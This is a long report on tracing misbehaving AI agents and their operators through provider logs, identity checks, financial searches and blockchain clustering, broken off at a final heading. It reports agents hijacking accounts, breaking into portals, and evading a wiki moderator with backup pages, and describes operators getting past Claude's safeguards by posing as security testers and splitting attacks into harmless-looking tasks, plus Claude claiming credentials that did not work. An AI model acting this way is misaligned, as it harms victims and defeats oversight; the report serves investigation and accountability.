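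The evidence in this case was behavioural. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said the hijacking and probing matched known behaviour by OpenAI's agents "to a tee", and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed. Such a match is usually weaker evidence than a shared credential or hostname, because another attacker can copy a method. Copying is unlikely here because the activity took place two months before anyone published how OpenAI's agents worked. Another company's agents might still have behaved similarly if given a similar task. OpenAI could settle the question by checking its internal logs, and its response suggests that it accepted the link.

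About four months passed between the hijackings and their discovery. The two account holders may have had no reason to notice anything, because the agents were using the accounts to examine Hugging Face. This is a problem for any system that relies on victims to report harm. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the behaviour in May. That is plausible, but in late May OpenAI's staff did notice agents posting messages and reaching the internet without permission, and the tests continued.

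The Nightingale Collective was also the first to link malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to OpenAI's agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the group had found it. OpenAI had more complete records, but a provider has to know what to look for in logs that contain a huge number of calls to outside services. An outsider who starts from one strange package has much less to search.

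### When the provider knows and others don't

An earlier incident suggests that a provider may find the link without disclosing it publicly. In June, agents were writing messages on a dormant German wiki. A moderator began deleting the messages, and the agents created backup pages in response. According to SiliconANGLE, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June, browsing the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that somebody at OpenAI had recognised the agents and stopped them.

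The wiki incident became public only later, through an outside report. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, or model behaviour that departs from what the developers want, mostly as a research question. It now thought it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents. If an agent's owner identifies it but keeps that private, the wiki's moderator still can't tell whose agent it is.

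Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said at the United Nations on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. The public therefore heard about it about three months later. People whose records are in a health portal have reason to want an earlier warning, even while investigators are still working out which agent was responsible.

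Two days later OpenAI said that its models had taken information from the websites of two US agencies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but that it had found no unauthorised access or compromised accounts. But *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents had read the Census data with publicly exposed keys. OpenAI may not regard the use of such a key as compromising an account. If the Census Bureau had used the key to trace the agents, though, it would presumably have started by investigating somebody who had merely failed to keep the key secret.

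On the same day, Transluce, a non-profit that researches AI, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a civil rights website run by the US Department of Education. It described the attempt as part of a wider set of agent activity that included exposed credentials and fake accounts. Fake accounts make tracing harder because, unlike stolen accounts, they have no legitimate owner who can say when she last used the account and who else had the password.

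### An unfinished search

Searching for accounts was much slower than tracing the July attack. One person briefed on the matter estimated to Reuters that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents of undesirable agent behavior by mid-September. The number was still rising as staff read through internal logs. The company, outside researchers and Albanese had publicly disclosed more than 15 incidents, ranging from spam-like messages to the break-in at Hugging Face.

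In early October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. It had already said the review would take months. We can't tell from the number of organisations how many accounts the agents used, because one account can affect several organisations and a cautious company might notify some that suffered no harm. But the number does show that the four accounts OpenAI listed in July were a small part of the matter.

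OpenAI probably had close to the best possible access to evidence for a search of this kind. It could read its agents' messages and compare them with its own network records without a court's permission. The importer's case involves far less data, but the importer's bank would depend on records held by others, who might refuse to share them or have already deleted them.

### Cases missing from the record

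Nobody can calculate from these reports how often investigators trace an agent, because the reports leave out cases where agents used an account quietly and nobody checked. Each reported incident became known because a victim noticed something, a provider checked its logs or an outsider went looking. The nine days it took to trace the Hugging Face attack may be much shorter than is typical, since large and damaging attacks attract more investigators. The May hijackings remained unknown for months even though they involved the same two companies.

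It is also hard to tell from the reports how often accusations are false. OpenAI confirmed its part in the July attack, but the other attributions rely to varying degrees on outsiders' judgement that the behaviour looked like that of OpenAI's agents. Once one company's agents are known for a certain kind of attack, researchers may be quicker to attribute the next one to them. Measuring that risk would require giving researchers a mixture of incidents whose sources were already known, including some caused by other companies' agents or by people, and counting the wrong attributions.

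OpenAI was both the AI provider and the principal, and this is the part of the case that carries over least well to the importer. Because OpenAI ran the agents for itself, it didn't have to work out which customer was behind an API key or whether someone had stolen that key. It also had no customer's privacy to protect, and once it suspected its own agents, it helped Hugging Face confirm the link. In the espionage campaign run through Claude Code, by contrast, the provider was Anthropic and the principal was a group trying to stay hidden.

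The accounts OpenAI described held files or ran software, and none was a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet. An agent that steals money also leaves a payment trail, which may help investigators. But the money can move again before two companies realize they are dealing with the same case. In July, the two companies involved didn't realize this until four days after the victim had gone public.

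## AI provider records: from API key to customer

When a customer runs the agent, the provider has to trace the API key to an account and the account to a person, which OpenAI didn't have to do in the Hugging Face case. Providers collect most of the relevant records for billing and enforcing their rules, so the records don't always identify who set the agent to work.

### What a provider can look up

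Every call to a hosted model arrives with an API key, which belongs to a customer account that providers usually call an organisation. Starting from the key, a provider can normally look up:

- the organisation's name and the email addresses of the people who manage it
- the payment card or invoice details
- the time of each call and the network address it came from
- the prompts and the model's answers, for as long as the provider keeps them
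- the result of an identity check, if there was one

The payment card identifies who pays, and the network address shows where the software connected from, which may be a rented server. What the customer types can reveal more than either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, that used Claude to look for security flaws. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates and found that one was interviewing for a hacking job at a security company. Sign-up forms don't ask for such details, so Anthropic presumably learned them from what the operators typed.

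Because the importer's six agents share a key, the provider can tell their calls apart only by reading the text. If the importer had given each agent its own key, the provider could identify the purchasing agent's calls without reading anything, and could stop only that agent.

### How long the text lasts

OpenAI publishes its retention periods in its API documentation, Anthropic in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google in *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud, which sells access to models from Google and other companies, has separate rules.

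| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the text to prevent harm; no text in the logs of customers approved for zero retention |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for text that a classifier flags, and 7 years for the classifier's scores; zero retention by agreement |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | Zero retention for approved projects |
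| Google Cloud | Not logged unless a classifier flags suspicious activity, then up to 90 days | No such logging by default for customers with a master agreement; 30 days for everything sent to certain advanced models |

If the importer's purchasing agent opened the wallet on 3 June and an accountant noticed the missing money on 10 July, the standard logs at OpenAI or Anthropic would have expired a week earlier, while the Gemini API's would last until 28 July. A classifier might have flagged the session, which would have kept its logs longer, but the session would look much like that of any other agent paying a supplier. OpenAI treats account, usage and billing data separately from prompts and answers, so the importer's name would probably outlast the text showing which agent acted.

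Under a zero-retention contract, the provider may never log the text of an API call. For approved projects, Google also removes network addresses and Google Account IDs before logging, according to its *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*. Google may still know from its billing records that a company used the API on a given day, but it can't match a particular call to that company.

Anthropic has narrowed this gap for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30 days' data retention for its Mythos-class models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Those contracts still apply to its other models, so a principal who wants no log can choose a less capable model.

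### Checking who the customer is

Banks are legally required to verify their customers' identities, but OpenAI and Anthropic ask for identification only in some situations. A provider may therefore have only a customer's email address and a working payment card.

OpenAI requires customers to pass a check to get access to certain models, features and programs (*API Organization Verification*). A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and official documents. An individual needs a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. That limit is stricter than the rule Biometric Update reported in April 2025, which let the same ID verify another organisation after 90 days. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had.

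Anthropic introduced identity checks in the spring of 2026. *Identity verification on Claude* says they cover certain capabilities, routine checks and other safety measures. A person verifying an organisation must show their own ID and provide the organisation's details. Persona, an outside company, holds the ID images, though Anthropic can view them and may disclose them in response to valid legal demands. Anthropic also asks for ID when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that don't comply. Google's abuse-monitoring rules for the Gemini API include warnings, usage limits, suspension and closure, but not identity checks.

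Even a genuine ID shows only who passed the check. If the importer's office manager used her passport to verify the company's account two years ago, it doesn't show who configured the purchasing agent.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that sell cloud computing to verify their foreign customers' identities, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The department hadn't finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks were based on a separate order from 2021. The proposal would have been most useful against agents that run on rented servers and don't use a hosted model. It would have done little for the importer's case, because it didn't cover domestic customers or the ordinary sale of access to a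 finished model.

### Customers who have customers of their own

When an agent reaches a model through another company's product, only that company has a list of the product's users. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. If one of those users runs a harmful agent, the provider can cut off the whole product or ask the company for the user's name.

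A business can buy access to Claude through Amazon or Google and pay that company, which gives investigators another company to ask for records. Anthropic says that data retained from its Mythos-class models stays in the cloud company's systems when customers use Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, but Google Cloud requires customers of two of these models to enable sharing the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. An investigator would be wise to send preservation requests to both the cloud company and Anthropic.

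Unauthorised resellers are harder to deal with because they deliberately hide their customers. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, such services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then sell access to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The reseller may know who its customers are, but it has no reason to help identify them.

Sometimes the end user doesn't know which provider is involved. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic's models in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, an engineer doing ordinary work, had given Kimi text that contained working credentials belonging to several Chinese companies. An investigator who found the credentials in Anthropic's log could easily assume that the owner of the fraudulent account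 that forwarded the text had stolen them.

### Stolen keys and borrowed identities

A stolen API key hides the attacker behind somebody else's name and provides free computing power. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. His software searched public program files for exposed keys, tested them and switched between them, so his calls were mixed in with the legitimate owners' calls. Criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

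Another attacker automatically switched to each victim's keys after obtaining them, so a single operation could appear under several innocent customers. Anthropic still connected these cases, so a provider can sometimes link activity using more than the account name. Network addresses and the content of the work are the obvious clues. If someone had stolen the importer's key, calls about attacking websites would stand out among purchase orders, especially if they came from an unfamiliar address. An outsider who wrote convincing purchase orders from the importer's own computer would be much harder to spot.

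Attackers can also turn identity checks against the people who pass them. The attacker who switched keys sent victims to imitation verification pages that relayed a real identity check, then took over the verified session once the victim had completed it. The service then had the victim's documents on file while the attacker used the account. The same trick could presumably work against an AI provider, and it would make the victim look guiltier than if there had been no check.

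### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In the best-known case of a provider tracing misuse to accounts, Anthropic investigated GTG-1002, its name for the group that ran the espionage campaign through Claude Code. This evidence is observational, because Anthropic chose the case, ran the investigation and wrote the report.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split their attacks into small tasks that looked harmless individually. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), these tactics worked long enough for the operators to begin their campaign, but their sustained activity led to their detection in mid-September 2025. At the campaign's peak, they made thousands of requests, at several per second, faster than anyone could by hand.

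Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Banning accounts immediately limits the damage sooner than waiting until the whole operation is mapped, but it can also alert the operators to the investigation.

The report labels the group and attributes its activity to the Chinese state, but it names no person. It doesn't say how many accounts there were, how the operators registered or paid for them, or what evidence connects them to the state. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since the details would help the group avoid detection next time. But without them, outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic found every account or banned somebody who wasn't involved.

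The bans ended those accounts' access to Claude but did not end the group's access to the victims' systems. Claude had collected and tested passwords there, and in one example it created a hidden user account. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Session logs could help a victim decide which credentials to cancel, because the passwords the agent tested had to pass through the model. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so a victim should check any list taken from the logs against its own login records before treating every entry as a compromised account.

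A provider also sees only the use of its own models. Chocron and colleagues cite an attacker who broke into several Mexican government bodies using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Neither company's log would have contained the whole operation.

### Thousands of accounts for one customer

The clearest figures on linked accounts come from another kind of misuse, unauthorized distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which Anthropic forbids others from doing with Claude without permission. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes several large distillation campaigns to Chinese AI companies.

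| Company named by Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic that Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026, across the whole campaign |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 relayed customer requests in ten days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3 million exchanges in ten days |

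Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself, so the figures deserve some caution. They do show that a provider can group accounts with different names and cards. Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in account metadata and tries to attribute a whole network to an organisation instead of banning its accounts one at a time.

Grouping accounts can miss some that an operator uses and can include other customers' activity. Anthropic banned the nearly 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool, but the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing everything in that pool to Alibaba would have been partly wrong. Similarly, two accounts that share a reseller's network address or payment method may have nothing else in common.

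### How authorities get the records

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets different requirements for different records. Congress wrote it for telephone and email companies, and courts have had little occasion to decide exactly how it applies to AI providers. In outline, it works like this:

| Request | What it obtains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | The provider keeps existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, but hands over nothing yet | A request from a government body, without a judge |
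| Subpoena | Name, address, connection times, network addresses, and card or bank account number | Usually no judge's approval in advance |
| Court order | Other account records, such as a list of calls without their text | Specific facts showing that the records are relevant |
| Warrant | Prompts and answers | A judge's finding of probable cause |
| Emergency disclosure | Whatever the provider decides is necessary | The provider's good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious injury |

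For the importer, timing matters most because a preservation request can't restore deleted text. The police would need to send one to OpenAI or Anthropic within 30 days, possibly before they knew which agent was involved. A stolen payment wouldn't justify an emergency disclosure. But the importer can consent to the release of its own records, so the police would need a warrant only if the evidence led to a stranger's account.

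A subpoena to the AI provider is often enough to get the card or account number that paid for the API, which links the provider's records to a bank. Investigators can use that number to search for accounts even when the provider no longer has the text of prompts and outputs, although a stolen card would lead them to another victim.

Police outside the United States usually must request records through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which the US Justice Department obtains the records for them. This often takes months. Countries with an agreement under the CLOUD Act of 2018, such as the United Kingdom and Australia, can send orders about serious crimes directly to US companies. For police elsewhere, an early preservation request may be the only way to stop the provider from deleting the text during the wait.

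Anthropic accepts government requests for content, other account records and emergency disclosure, according to its transparency page, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The company publishes the number of requests in separate half-yearly reports, but that number wouldn't show how often the records led to the right person.

### The privacy case against longer retention

Keeping every prompt for two years would make the importer's investigation easier, but it would also make it easier to pry into the affairs of everyone else who used the service. Prompts contain health records, business plans and passwords. They may also describe people who have never dealt with the provider, as the Moonshot case shows. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI argues that keeping sensitive content can conflict with customers' security obligations and their commitments to the people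 they serve. Stored text can also leak, and authorities can demand it.

Anthropic replies that some misuse shows up only across many requests. An attacker may try hundreds of versions of a forbidden question, or split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic blocks staff from reading retained text by default, lets a small approved group review it, and records each access in a log that reviewers can't alter.

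OpenAI accepts that patterns across requests matter, but proposes to find them without showing its staff the text. Under its Private Safety Processing system, the text can stay in storage the customer controls while automated checks look for misuse. Staff receive only the type and severity of a problem. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers, and OpenAI's API documentation now lists it as an option.

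This may work well for detecting misuse but is much less useful for tracing. If a victim reports an invoice number, a warning that contains only a category and severity can't confirm that the agent read that number. The customer can choose to share the text, which would help an honest importer clear itself, but a dishonest principal would refuse or might already have deleted it.

For tracing, keeping everyone's logs for a short period and quickly preserving the relevant ones after a specific complaint seems better than either extreme. The evidence in the importer's case would still have been deleted, because the accountant noticed the loss after 37 days. Keeping all logs for 60 days would have saved the evidence, but it would also have stored every innocent customer's text for twice as long.

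### Bans, appeals and missed accounts

Providers publish far more about the accounts they ban than about the harmful accounts they miss. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans.

Anthropic overturned about 0.1 per cent of all bans, or 3.3 per cent of those appealed. Neither figure is an error rate, because many banned users never appeal. Some are fraudsters who open another account, and others are innocent people who give up or don't know they can appeal. If 3.3 per cent of all bans were wrong, there would have been about 47,000 wrongful bans, but people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so it can miss its own mistakes.

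Most of Anthropic's bans have little to do with the detailed investigations in its threat reports. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selecting those with enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. Its September 2026 report likewise presents its cases as the most notable ones, not as typical misuse. Both sets of cases are good evidence of what a provider can sometimes find, but not of how often it finds it.

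An outside auditor could measure both kinds of error. It could open test accounts that behave like harmful agents and count how many the provider misses, then check a random sample of bans for mistakes, including bans nobody appealed. The sample should include customers whose keys were stolen, because a ban cuts them off while the attacker switches to another stolen key.

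## Financial records: finding every bank account and wallet tied to a suspect

A card number from an AI provider's billing records leads investigators to one bank. The cardholder may have accounts at several others, and those banks have no reason to look for them. In the United States, section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 counter-terrorism law, lets investigators ask thousands of financial institutions at once whether they have accounts for a suspect. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the national financial intelligence unit within the Treasury, forwards the requests.

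### A request under section 314(a)

An ordinary request goes through six steps:

1. A law enforcement agency that is investigating terrorism or money laundering applies to FinCEN. It can be federal, state or local, or come from the European Union. FinCEN can also start a search for itself or for another part of the Treasury. A victim, a bank or an AI provider can't.
2. The agency certifies in writing that it reasonably suspects everyone it names, on credible evidence. Under the rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*, it must also supply enough identifiers to tell people with similar names apart, such as a date of birth, an address and a social security number.
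3. FinCEN puts the names on a secure website and notifies a contact person at each institution, normally every two weeks. The list includes addresses and any known aliases, in files that the institution can load into its own search software.
4. Each institution searches its records once. It looks for accounts the person has now or had in the past 12 months, and for transactions in the past six months that didn't go through an account, such as a money order bought with cash. ABA Banking Journal (2026) notes that the search must include account records kept on paper, but not paper transaction records that the law doesn't require the bank to keep.
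5. An institution that finds a match has two weeks from the posting date to report it, which it does by ticking a box beside the name. If it finds nothing, it doesn't reply.
6. The agency gets a subpoena or other legal order for the account records themselves, because a match is only a lead.

In a money-laundering case, the agency must also certify that the matter is significant and that it couldn't find the information by ordinary methods, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal* (2025). This could exclude the importer's case because, although moving stolen money through a wallet may well be money laundering, one theft from a 40-person company may not be significant enough.

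An ordinary search can take a month, because a request may wait up to two weeks for the next posting and the institutions then have two weeks to answer. In emergencies, FinCEN can send a list between the regular postings and set a shorter deadline. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank examiners use, gives no standard deadline for these emergency requests. Even a same-day reply would be too late if the money had already left the wallet.

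Unless the request requires it, an institution also doesn't have to report accounts that the suspect opens after the search. That gap is tolerable when the suspect is a person who opens a new account every few years. It is more serious if an agent can open several in an afternoon, as the importer's agent might have done with the finance manager's details.

A bank doesn't have to block anything when it finds a match. FinCEN strongly discourages banks from closing an account only because its owner was on a list. This is sensible because nobody corrects the lists when investigators clear a suspect.

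### What the totals count

ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2026) reports 9,091 requests from late 2002 to 23 June 2026, 8,151 about money laundering and 940 about terrorism. The journal reported in October that the total had reached 9,403 by 15 September. Requests averaged 26 a week over the summer, compared with about 20 a week in the 2025 fiscal year and 9 a week in 2021. FinCEN attributes part of the earlier growth to a 2023 change that let agencies file requests electronically.

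FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest yearly count of matches. In fiscal year 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects. FinCEN sent the requests to 13,887 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses, about nine per subject.

An institution ticks the same box whether the suspect has one account there or five, and whether the match is an account or a single cash transaction, so nine responses could mean more or fewer than nine accounts. The responses also don't show how many of the accounts were connected to the crime. Most people who use nine financial institutions have ordinary reasons for it, such as a mortgage, a pension or an old savings account.

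In 2024, according to FinCEN, federal agencies made 782 requests. Institutions ran about 78.6 million searches in response, counting each name at each institution separately, and confirmed about 58,700 matches. Fewer than one search in a thousand found a match, because any one suspect banks with only a few of the thousands of institutions on the list. FinCEN estimates that the requests cost the institutions $637 million, or nearly $11,000 a match.

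These statistics can't show how many accounts the searches missed. Calculating that would require a complete list of a suspect's accounts from another source, and investigators use 314(a) because they don't have one. FinCEN doesn't seem to know the number. In its 2025 notice, it asked institutions how often their software flags the wrong customer and whether the software ever misses an account that the institution later discovers.

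There are several ways for a search to miss one:

- The institution wasn't on the list. In 2024 FinCEN sent requests to 12,839 institutions, about 2.2 per cent of those the rule covers. Most of the others are businesses such as estate agents, car dealers and the local agents of money-transfer companies. But only about a third of the recipients were banks or credit unions, or roughly 4,300 of the 9,384 that FinCEN counts in the country. The real gap is probably smaller, since one contact person can serve a whole banking group.
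- The institution didn't do the search. Because silence means "no match", investigators can't distinguish a bank without the suspect's account from a bank that forgot to look. A bank that discovers such a lapse has to go back over the previous year's requests.
- The account is abroad. Unless a request specifically allows it, a bank can't share the list with its foreign branches.
- The account is in another name. A relative, a shell company or a stranger whose identity somebody stole won't match.

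An agent makes the last of these more likely, because it can work through whichever person's login it has been given or has found.

### Other ways to search

Investigators have four other main channels, each of which starts from different information.

| Channel | What the search starts from | How fast it answers | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(a) | A suspect's name and identifiers | Two weeks from posting, or sooner in an emergency | The institutions that have a match |
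| Suspicious activity reports | Any detail that a bank put in a report | At once, if a bank has already filed one | The bank's account of what it noticed |
| Section 314(b) | Whatever one bank decides to share with another | Possibly within minutes, but nobody has to reply | Whatever the other bank agrees to share |
| EU account registers | An account holder's name or an account number | At once, within one country | Accounts and their owners, without payments |
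| Exchange between intelligence units | A name, an account or a payment | Varies by country | What the foreign unit has or can obtain |

A suspicious activity report is a bank's confidential notice to FinCEN that a customer or payment looked wrong. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year, and 464 agencies can search them directly. A report may contain a network address or a wallet address as well as a name, so an investigator who has only a wallet address might find the bank customer who sent money to it. But a bank generally has 30 days to file after it detects something suspicious, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect, so the importer's bank might not have filed anything when the police first searched.

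The database can contain only what somebody noticed or had to report. According to FinCEN, 38.8 per cent of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to a suspicious activity report or a report of a large cash transaction, so most apparently had no such report to find. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service had filings on the main subject in 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened, though about one case in nine began with a filing.

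Even the higher figure may not apply to agents. The cash reports, which banks must file for transactions above $10,000, outnumber suspicious activity reports by more than four to one, and they turned up for the main subject in two thirds of the tax investigators' cases. Software can't bring cash to a bank, so a search for an agent's accounts has to rely much more on suspicious activity reports, which depend on a bank noticing something odd.

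Section 314(b) lets banks and other financial institutions share information about suspected crime directly with one another and protects them from being sued for it. More than 7,200 had registered by the 2025 fiscal year. They mentioned such sharing in about 65,480 suspicious activity reports, a little over 1 per cent of the total.

Banks had hesitated to share information about fraud under Section 314(b) because they weren't sure that its legal protection applied. On 12 June 2026 FinCEN issued guidance confirming that it does. The U.S. Department of the Treasury gives examples of what banks can share, including network addresses, logins from places far apart, and new payees who soon receive large transfers. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) adds that institutions can share such details while the activity is still going on, and with a bank that may have no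 connection to the customer. They still can't share a suspicious activity report or reveal that one exists.

This is the importer's most promising American channel. If its bank and the wallet service are both registered, the bank could send the network address used to log in as the finance manager, and the wallet service could check for accounts opened from that address. The wallet service would be free to ignore the request. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that a group representing large banks welcomed the guidance but asked Congress to remove the remaining legal uncertainty, so some banks may stay cautious.

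EU law requires each member state to have a central register or search system that shows who owns or controls each bank account, so the national financial intelligence unit can look up a person without asking every bank. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering directive extends these systems to accounts at cryptocurrency companies and requires the European Commission to connect the national systems by July 2029. Until then, an investigator in Spain who suspects that someone has an account in Estonia generally has to ask the Estonian authorities.

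A register is faster than an American 314(a) request and doesn't rely on thousands of institutions to search properly, but it gives the government a list of every account holder in the country, most of whom are not suspects. A 314(a) request avoids that, but it sends the names of people who may be innocent to nearly 14,000 institutions. Neither system would find a wallet whose owner holds the keys, because no company has an account to report.

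For accounts in other countries, FinCEN can ask its counterparts in the Egmont Group, a network of 182 financial intelligence units. In fiscal year 2025, it sent 539 requests abroad, received 1,131 and gave 1,115 responses. It also received 888 unsolicited pieces of information. FinCEN's yearly review doesn't report how long any of this took, and a high response rate doesn't mean the responses located the right accounts.

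### Searching for an agent that has no name

The 314(a) rule covers any "individual, entity, or organization", and an AI agent is none of these. It has no date of birth or social security number, and it wouldn't be in a bank's list of customers anyway. So a search for an agent's accounts has to start from something else, such as its principal, a device, a network address or a payment. This is an inference from how the channels work, since neither the rule nor FinCEN's (2025) fact sheet on the programme mentions AI agents.

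Official guidance so far offers little help with finding the accounts an AI agent uses. The Treasury's announcement of the June 2026 guidance doesn't discuss agents. Of the 12 alerts, advisories and analyses that FinCEN lists for the 2025 fiscal year, the closest in subject covers criminals who use deepfakes, or AI-generated images and recordings of people, to deceive banks.

It is simplest to start from the principal, here the finance manager, but a search for her would return her mortgage lender and pension fund along with the bank and the wallet service. To find out which the agent had used, investigators would need a separate legal order for each institution's login records. The search would also miss any account the agent had opened in a supplier's name.

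Investigators may not be able to start there. If they believe that an outsider stole the finance manager's password, they have good reason to look for other accounts in her name, because the thief may have opened some. But a 314(a) request requires them to certify that they reasonably suspect her of money laundering or terrorism, which they can't honestly do if they regard her as a victim. She could ask institutions herself whether they have an account in her name, but she would have to guess which ones to ask. The rule that protects innocent people from having their finances exposed therefore also blocks a search that would help her. A European register partly avoids the problem, because investigators can look up a name without sending a message to thousands of banks.

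A shared network address can link accounts held in different names, which helps when an agent uses several people's logins. It can also link unrelated accounts. All 40 of the importer's employees may share one address at the office, and an agent on a rented server may share one with the hosting company's other customers. A shared address is therefore only a reason to check an account's other records.

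A payment is often the best place to start, because the victim already has its details. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer through FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, FinCEN passes the details to the financial intelligence unit of the receiving country, which can try to stop the money there. In the 2025 fiscal year the programme handled 815 transactions worth $362.6 million, and its partners froze half of that sum. No one needed to know who or what had sent the payment instructions, but investigators can find only the next account from each payment.

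### Who controls an agent's wallet

An agent is seldom the only one able to spend the money in its wallet, whether it opened a custodial wallet, generated its own keys or got the wallet from its developer. If the key is in a file on a company's computer, anyone who can read the file can copy the key, including the employee who configured the agent and a hacker who got in later. Some services keep the key themselves and sign any transaction the agent requests, up to a limit the customer sets. Others require two of three parties to approve a payment, and the agent may be one of the three.

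The blockchain does not record who holds a wallet's key. A valid signature proves that somebody used the key, but not whether it was the agent, its developer or a thief. Copying a key leaves no trace on the public ledger. An investigator who has found an agent's wallet therefore still has to find out who else had the key by checking company files and access logs and interviewing people.

### Grouping addresses by owner

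Since one person can create many addresses, investigators try to work out which ones belong together. This is called address clustering, and on Bitcoin it relies mainly on two rules. Suppose the ledger shows these two payments, in bitcoin and ignoring fees:

```
Payment 1:   A (0.4) + B (0.5)   →   C (0.7) + D (0.2)
Payment 2:   D (0.2) + E (0.6)   →   F (0.8)
```

The common-spending rule is the assumption that addresses funding the same transaction have the same owner, because spending from each address requires its key. It groups A with B, and D with E.

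The change rule identifies which address probably received the payer's leftover money. Bitcoin software has to spend the whole of each sum it has received, so it usually sends any remainder back to the payer at a new address. In payment 1, either C or D is probably the payer's change address. If C has received money before and D has never appeared on the ledger, D is more likely. Treating D as the payer's address joins the two pairs into a cluster of four addresses (A, B, D and E).

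A wrong guess about D can bring many unrelated addresses into the cluster. Suppose the payer was buying something for 0.2 bitcoin from a shop that creates a new address for every sale. Then D and E belong to the shop, and the cluster wrongly combines the shop's addresses with the suspect's. Every other address that ever paid together with E would join the cluster too, and an investigator might ask a bank about the shop's entire income.

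The common-spending rule can also fail. Some privacy software combines several people's payments into one transaction to defeat it. A custodial service may also pool its customers' money and pay from many addresses at once. The cluster then correctly identifies the service but reveals nothing about the customer. In the importer's case, the ledger might lead only as far as the wallet service, and investigators would need the service's internal records to go further.

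Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues (2022), in *How to Peel a Million*, tried to make the change rule more reliable. They studied peel chains, in which someone starts with a large sum, pays out a small part, sends the remainder to a new address and repeats this many times. Their method decides which output continues the chain by comparing technical features of successive transactions, such as the address format and the settings chosen by the wallet software. In tests on clusters whose ownership was already known, it made far fewer false links than earlier versions of the change rule.

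That is good evidence that clustering can work on Bitcoin and that the results depend on which version of the rule an investigator uses. It is less informative about agents, because the method needs a long series of payments with recognisable patterns, and an agent's wallet may make three payments and never be used again. If many agents create their wallets with the same toolkit, their transactions may also share technical features, which would make different owners look alike.

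Many agents won't use Bitcoin. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for programs that handle money, keeps a running balance for each address, much like a bank account. An ordinary payment there comes from one address and leaves no change, so neither rule applies. Investigators have to rely on other signs, such as which address first funded a wallet or which exchange account it pays into. Researchers would need to test those signs separately, preferably on wallets they had given to agents themselves, so that they knew who owned each one.

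### Clustering in court

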